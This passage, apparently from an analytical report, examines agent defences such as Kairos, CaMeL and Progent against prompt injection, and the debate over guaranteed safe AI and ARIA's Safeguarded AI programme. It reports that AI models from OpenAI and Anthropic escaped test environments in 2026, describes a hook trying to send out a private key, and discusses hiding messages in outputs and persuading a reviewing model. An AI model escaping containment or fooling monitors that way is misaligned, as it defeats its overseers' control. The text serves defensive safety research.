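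Kairos can also delay its decision about a suspicious action. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and intercepts outgoing file changes and network requests. It puts a suspicious file change into a copy that only the agent can read, and it can hold back a request while giving the agent a stand-in reply, so the agent continues working. In the example, the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, and the policy blocks the request. A separate language model then reviews what happened and discards the hook before it reaches the real project.

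Kairos makes three guarantees about an agent's effects, even if the agent is hostile. Every outside effect passes through a monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold if the agent's virtual machine has no other outlet, the monitor and its host work correctly, and the company providing the agent's language model does not collude with the attacker. Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. A written policy decides most cases, and a reviewing model, which an attacker's text might persuade, decides the rest.

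On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of its tasks, about as many as an undefended agent. Refusing every doubtful effect instead of holding it barely changed attack success but cut task completion to 42.7 per cent. In the AutoDojo test, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

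AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers connected the monitor to named tool calls instead of real files and network traffic. The attack results therefore do not test the virtual machine, and they may overstate how well the monitor judges actions when it receives only file paths and web requests.

Holding effects also has practical limits. If the agent needs a web page to continue, the monitor must decide on that request before sending it. Later steps may also depend on something the monitor is holding. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, success was 90 per cent of its usual level in tasks that continued past one held effect, and 62 per cent in tasks that continued past two or more.

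### Checking the final outcome

All of these designs check steps along the way. Saltzer, Reed and Clark explained in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) why such checks cannot be enough. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check the data on every link, but errors in a computer's memory or on its disk can still corrupt the file. The full remedy is for the receiving computer to read the stored file back and compare its checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, with the original's. If the two differ, the computers copy the file again.

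Saltzer, Reed and Clark describe a case at MIT in which each link checked its data, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. One of the gateways between networks had a fault that occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. The fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printouts. Saltzer, Reed and Clark concluded that only the programs at the two ends can fully check such a transfer. Checks along the way are still worth having if they reduce how often the transfer must be repeated.

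For the family, the corresponding check is to compare the bank account with the 2,000-euro limit. This would reveal the hotel's fee even if the fee had crossed an interface that nobody had listed. However, while a computer can copy a file again, the family may not get its money back, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a passport.

The check is most useful just before an irreversible step. A company could let its coding agent delete orders in a copy of the database, count the real orders that are missing and only then apply the change. The travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues places such a check before payment. In their version, a travel agency's agent arranges the trip, and the Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee until that agent proves that all three nights have confirmed bookings and that the visa has been granted. If Goal(*s*) is this condition on the record and Goal_W(*w*)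 the outcome the family wants, the payment is justified when

ρ(*w*, *s*) and Goal(*s*) together imply Goal_W(*w*).

This proof still relies on the record, so it is weaker than the file comparison. If a hotel confirms a booking by mistake, the agency gets its fee and the family has no room. A telephone call to the hotel would separately check whether the family has a room.

### Comparing the strategies

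The conditions in this table are those that link a formal guarantee to the world.

| Strategy | Condition it helps to secure | Main cost | What people must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed actions (PocketFlow) | Coverage, within a detailed model of the software | The agent can do only a few kinds of thing | No effect bypasses the software, and the policy is adequate |
| Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | Isolation of the plan from untrusted text | Almost three times the tokens, and fewer completed tasks | The user's request is trustworthy and side channels do little harm |
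| Labels (FIDES) | Fidelity of the labels to the data's origin | Some tasks break the policy | Each source has the right label, and the choice of steps reveals nothing important |
| Privilege rules (Progent) | None by itself, since it enforces rules that may be inadequate | In one test, 15 times the language-model calls | The rules suit the task, and the approver refuses harmful expansions |
| Proof for each call (the Airlock) | Compliance of the record, given coverage | A formal contract, tool models and many proofs | Isolation, fidelity and adequacy hold, and outside services keep their promises |
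| Held effects (Kairos) | Isolation | 18 to 34 per cent more tokens, and delays | The virtual machine has no other outlet, and the reviewing model judges well |
| Outcome check | Fidelity at the time of the check | Harm may already have occurred | The evidence is independent of the agent's record |

Several of these designs work well together. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox beneath their verified software, and a bank statement can reveal an error in any of the other designs. Engineers still have to check that the parts are compatible in what they pass to each other, as with any combination of safe components.

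### Whether moving the boundary helps

Every row of the table exchanges one unproved assumption for another, but some exchanges are worth making. CaMeL no longer has to assume that a language model will never obey instructions in a stranger's text, an assumption nobody can test exhaustively. It relies instead on assumptions about an interpreter and its policy, and the interpreter is ordinary software that engineers can test and perhaps verify. CapScope makes a similar improvement by fixing the limit on permissions before any agent reads the project.

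Progent with automatic approval is a less convincing exchange, because although one language model no longer acts freely on an attacker's text, another reads the same text and decides what to permit. If a person approves each expansion of permissions, the system depends on that person's attention, which is easier to sustain when requests are rare. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo experiments, 6 per cent of updates required approval.

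Engineers can also test a boundary more thoroughly when fewer channels cross it. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent can act, whereas Kairos has to guard only a file channel, a network channel and the channel to the user. But these channels carry less information about what each action means, so Kairos's checks are more complete but each action is harder to judge.

Moon and Varshney also argue that their remaining assumption does not become less true as AI models improve, because whether the running software matches its formal description is a fact about ordinary code. That is correct, but an existing mismatch becomes more dangerous when a more capable model can find it. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through an existing flaw that a weaker model might never have found. A small boundary is valuable partly because it gives engineers a better chance of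 finding such flaws first.

It also helps if people can test the new assumption before relying on it. An engineer can take a few minutes to log in to the agent's account and try to reach a forbidden address, and can repeat the test after every update. The family can't test whether a hotel will someday add a fee, so a payment provider that caps each charge is a better boundary than the hotel's price list. They can test the cap by attempting a payment one euro above it.

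## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A family can test a payment provider's cap in a minute, but some researchers want guarantees for AI systems that drive vehicles, balance power grids or screen DNA, where the boundary has to enclose a large part of the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this programme. The paper, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds.

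### World model, specification and verifier

The programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

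Suppose an AI system drives a delivery van. According to the world model, the brakes reduce the van's speed by at least *a* = 5 metres per second every second, so a van travelling at speed *v* stops within *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The specification requires it to be able to stop within the clear road ahead, *d*, so the verifier approves a speed only if

*v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 40 metres, so the check passes when 50 metres are clear. On ice the brakes may slow the van by only 2 metres per second each second. The van then needs 100 metres to stop and hits an obstacle 50 metres ahead, even though the proof about the model is correct.

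The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues is meant to exclude such cases by requiring the world model to include all future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. This is the coverage condition from the travel contract, but that contract had to describe only a few tools, while the van's model has to describe weather, road surfaces and other drivers. A model for an AI system that gives advice would have to describe the people who follow it. The interface between the world model and the world depends on more assumptions than any other in a safety argument.

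The paper ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no world model, and at level 1 the model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3 human experts have audited every cause and effect in the model, and at level 4 someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to achieve the higher levels for sensors but not for social phenomena.

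They also want the model to represent its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. To reach 99 per cent over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100,000.

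The formula shows how quickly small doubts add up, but someone has to supply ε from outside the model. It is also hard to find a value that stays valid when an AI system chooses the steps. A system optimized for fast delivery may choose an icy short cut because the model overestimates the brakes there, so errors that are rare on typical roads could be common on the roads the system chooses.

The paper suggests handling human behaviour by listing possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the specification holds for each. It also recommends monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is wrong. A van cannot just switch off on a motorway, so it would need a trustworthy backup controller to bring it to a stop.

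### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for safety-critical sectors.

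The programme then changed course because AI was improving faster than its director had expected, as he explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ordinary models would probably soon have most of the abilities the programme needed, so ARIA cancelled plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI. It moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

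ARIA later cancelled the second phase of physical applications as well and turned to cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that the physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says this assumption proved false. The first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he now advises the programme.

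In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

None of ARIA's stated reasons for the change is that physical systems proved impossible to model, so the change does not confirm the sceptics' case. But it means the programme will produce less evidence against their case.

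### The sceptics' argument

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson, in a separate critique, made the best-known objections. Their case can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee holds only relative to its world model.
2. Nobody can establish an adequate model for the threats that matter most.
3. A capable AI system will find the gap between the model and the world.
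4. The guarantee therefore adds little to ordinary threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

Both critics hold the first premise. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

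Both also hold the second, and both discuss a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

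The third premise is less central to either critique. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of the programme, is one of the premise's firmest supporters. He expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness in our infrastructure, and concludes that only proof can protect it. The sceptics can accept the same premise and conclude that the AI systems will exploit whatever the proof leaves out.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Dickson concludes that researchers should look for other ways to protect against the most serious threats. Both still want engineers to use verification on software.

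### Bounds in place of predictions

In a published reply to these critiques, Ammann accepts the first premise, which follows from the definition of a guarantee, but disputes the second. A world model can be sound without being precise, provided it never excludes anything that can happen.

For example, the van's engineers could assume that its brakes achieve only 2 metres per second every second on any road. With 50 metres clear, the highest speed the verifier would approve is

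√(2 × 2 × 50) ≈ 14 metres per second.

The van would then stop in time on the ice without any model of where the ice is, but it would also drive at 14 metres per second on dry roads, where 20 would be safe.

Some bounds hold indefinitely without any simulation. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If *m* is its mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring, *v* its speed and *x* its distance from the resting point, its energy

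*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

stays constant, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With *E* = 2 joules and *k* = 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from its resting point. Nobody has to calculate where it is at any moment, although the bound does assume that nobody pushes it.

These examples refute the claim that a safety proof always needs a detailed simulation, but they do not show that a useful bound exists for every threat. To bound the risk from viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any viral protein could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus enter. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. She accepts that this check is too difficult at present and would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also leaves out other routes to harm, such as using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the DNA into human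 cells, which Dickson mentions.

Omohundro responds by changing what the machine has to prove. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would synthesise only those. The theorem would then be about a digital lock, which engineers can design to be easy to verify, and the board would make the biological judgement. This proposal is much more realistic. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI agent that verifies whether a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, and Dickson's objection still applies to that agent.

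Even the lock has a physical interface, and Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine they have is the one described in the proof. Advocates suggest hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. The buyer would then rely on the tamper sensor instead of a full inspection, which is an improvement if the sensor is easier to test.

### When an AI system searches for the gap

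Omohundro compares the programme to bridge building, where engineers follow design rules and the bridges usually last a very long time. Another participant in the debate replied that these rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that obeyed every rule. Similarly, a safety margin large enough to absorb honest mistakes may be too small for an AI system that searches for exceptions to the rules.

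Advocates therefore try to limit what the AI system can exploit. One method is to verify only the next few moments. Before each one-second step, the van's verifier could check that a simple backup controller could still stop the van afterwards. At 20 metres per second, the van travels 20 metres during the step and needs another 40 to stop, so it needs 60 metres of clear road. Proving this is far easier than proving that the van will never crash, but the proof still depends on the estimate of how well the brakes work.

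Ammann also suggests requiring a proof that the AI system's answer is the only acceptable one. If there are 1,024 acceptable delivery schedules, the system can hide a ten-bit message in its choice, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If there is only one, it can either give that schedule or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This limits hidden messages, but it does not help if the only acceptable schedule is dangerous for a reason the model omits.

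Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference is weak because a verifier's model has to cover every route to an attacker's goal, while the attacker only needs an accurate model of one. The attacker's model might also exist only in the weights of a neural network that nobody can audit.

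### What a proof adds to a threat model

Any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. A written threat model can also do this, and it takes less work to produce.

A proof has a clear advantage over a written list because it fails if the stated assumptions are insufficient. A threat model for the van might omit the brakes, but a proof that the van will stop requires some figure for them. Attempts at proof also reveal real faults, as OSS-Verify's did in open-source libraries. The sceptical conclusion is therefore too strong for systems that engineers can describe exactly. It is more convincing where most of the doubt is about the description itself.

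The sceptics' best rejoinder is about scope. Hatfield-Dodds complained, in response to Ammann, that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether it is feasible, but argue for its importance by claiming that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for outcomes that depend on individual people, yet she also intends it for AI systems that might be able to manipulate anyone who talks to them. Another critic asked how anybody could write a sound, conservative model of human psychology. A model in which people may react to a message in any way would be sound, but no message would be provably safe under it.

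She answers that such an AI system should be kept in secure containment and used only for problems with formal answers, such as balancing an electricity grid. Many narrow applications could together protect much of the infrastructure that a hostile AI system or person would attack. This goal is reasonable but smaller than the name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests.

### The earlier dispute over program verification

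Computer scientists had a similar argument decades ago. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so they expected that nobody would read these proofs or come to trust them in the same way. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but not about how a physical machine will behave when it runs a program. His argument, which is close to Smith's about models and the world, drew an angry response from supporters of verification.

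Later practice counts against the 1979 prediction. Proof checkers made it unnecessary for anyone to read the proofs. CompCert has about 100,000 lines of them, and its verified parts withstood years of CPU time in testing. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built verified flight-control software for aircraft including a manned helicopter. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert attackers could not break it. But the social process continues for the theorem statements, which people still have to read and discuss.

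Practical success could not refute Fetzer's distinction, which is a logical one, but it did show that a guarantee with physical premises can be very useful. Millions of machines that run every day support the premise that a processor follows its manual. Nobody has comparable evidence for a model of how a society will respond to a new AI system, so success with compilers is little evidence that the more ambitious forms of guaranteed safe AI will work.

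Omohundro blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. The labor that verification requires is a simpler explanation for its slow spread. ARIA puts the effort to verify seL4's 9,300 lines of code at 27 person-years, while Anthropic uses a figure of 20. At ARIA's figure, one person verifies about 340 lines a year.

### Digital and physical systems

The two sides agree most about software, and ARIA's move to cybersecurity has brought its programme closer to that common ground. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), covers only attacks made by sending data to running code. It excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. It cites an estimate that attacks that do not rely on phishing, deception or compromised suppliers account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

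In the summer 2026 incidents, OpenAI's models escaped through a software flaw of the kind that verified isolation software is meant to exclude. But Anthropic's models reached the internet through a misconfiguration, which a proof about such software would not have prevented if it assumed the correct configuration.

Some purely digital guarantees are also out of reach. One critic asks how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need a description of every such server. Moon and Varshney's containment theorem avoids this problem because it guarantees limits only on which actions leave the agent, not on their effects elsewhere.

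Whether engineers can put trustworthy bounds on a system's surroundings is therefore a more useful distinction than whether the system is physical or digital. Engineers can test a van's brakes on ice, for example, but nobody can list everything connected to the internet.

### Whether partial guarantees create false confidence

Hatfield-Dodds favours monitoring AI systems in use, but thinks monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is wrong if the guarantee is conditional, because a monitor can check whether the condition holds. In the van, for instance, it could measure how quickly the brakes are slowing the wheels and the vehicle. His argument is stronger as an objection to the word "guarantee", which most people understand as unconditional.

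In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA claims that if developers specify a system's possible behaviours and prove that the code stays within them, there is "nothing left for the attacker to find". ARIA later qualifies this claim, warning that the specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real attacks, and that the trusted computing base may rest on false assumptions.

ARIA has at least acted on the warning, and its call funds an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, developers build and verify a component for six weeks, the attackers try to break it for one, and everyone reviews the results in the final week. The first cycle was due to begin in September 2026. Records of these attacks could show how often verified components fail and which assumptions caused the failures, although ARIA has an interest in the outcome.

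There is good evidence that people forget the conditions on a proof. For example, web pages called seL4 "unhackable". It is less clear that people then take greater risks. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much organisations test and monitor similar systems with and without proofs.

### Whether cheap proofs change the balance

Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but thought it would help little with models and specifications before it became superhuman. Dickson was right about proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which general-purpose AI models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. OSS-Verify's 239 proofs about real libraries are stronger evidence, because those libraries were not written to be easy to verify.

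The second part now looks too pessimistic about software, because the AI agents that described CPython's functions in Lean could check their work by running the original program. Such checks are rarely possible for a virus or a city. An AI system could propose a model of either in minutes, but checking that it was sound would still take slow, expensive experiments.

Ammann similarly holds that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions in them. The sceptics could accept all of this, but would add that they had doubted the specifications and assumptions from the beginning.

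AI labour also helps attackers. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. This increases the value of removing whole classes of bugs by proof, but also the likelihood that attackers will target any unproved layer. ARIA expects them to turn to compilers and hardware, and wants proofs to extend down to those layers. For a firewall or a compression library, engineers can describe each further layer and reuse the description many times, so making proofs easier to produce considerably strengthens the case for the programme. It helps much less with an AI system that advises people or acts throughout an economy, because the labour of producing proofs was never the main obstacle.
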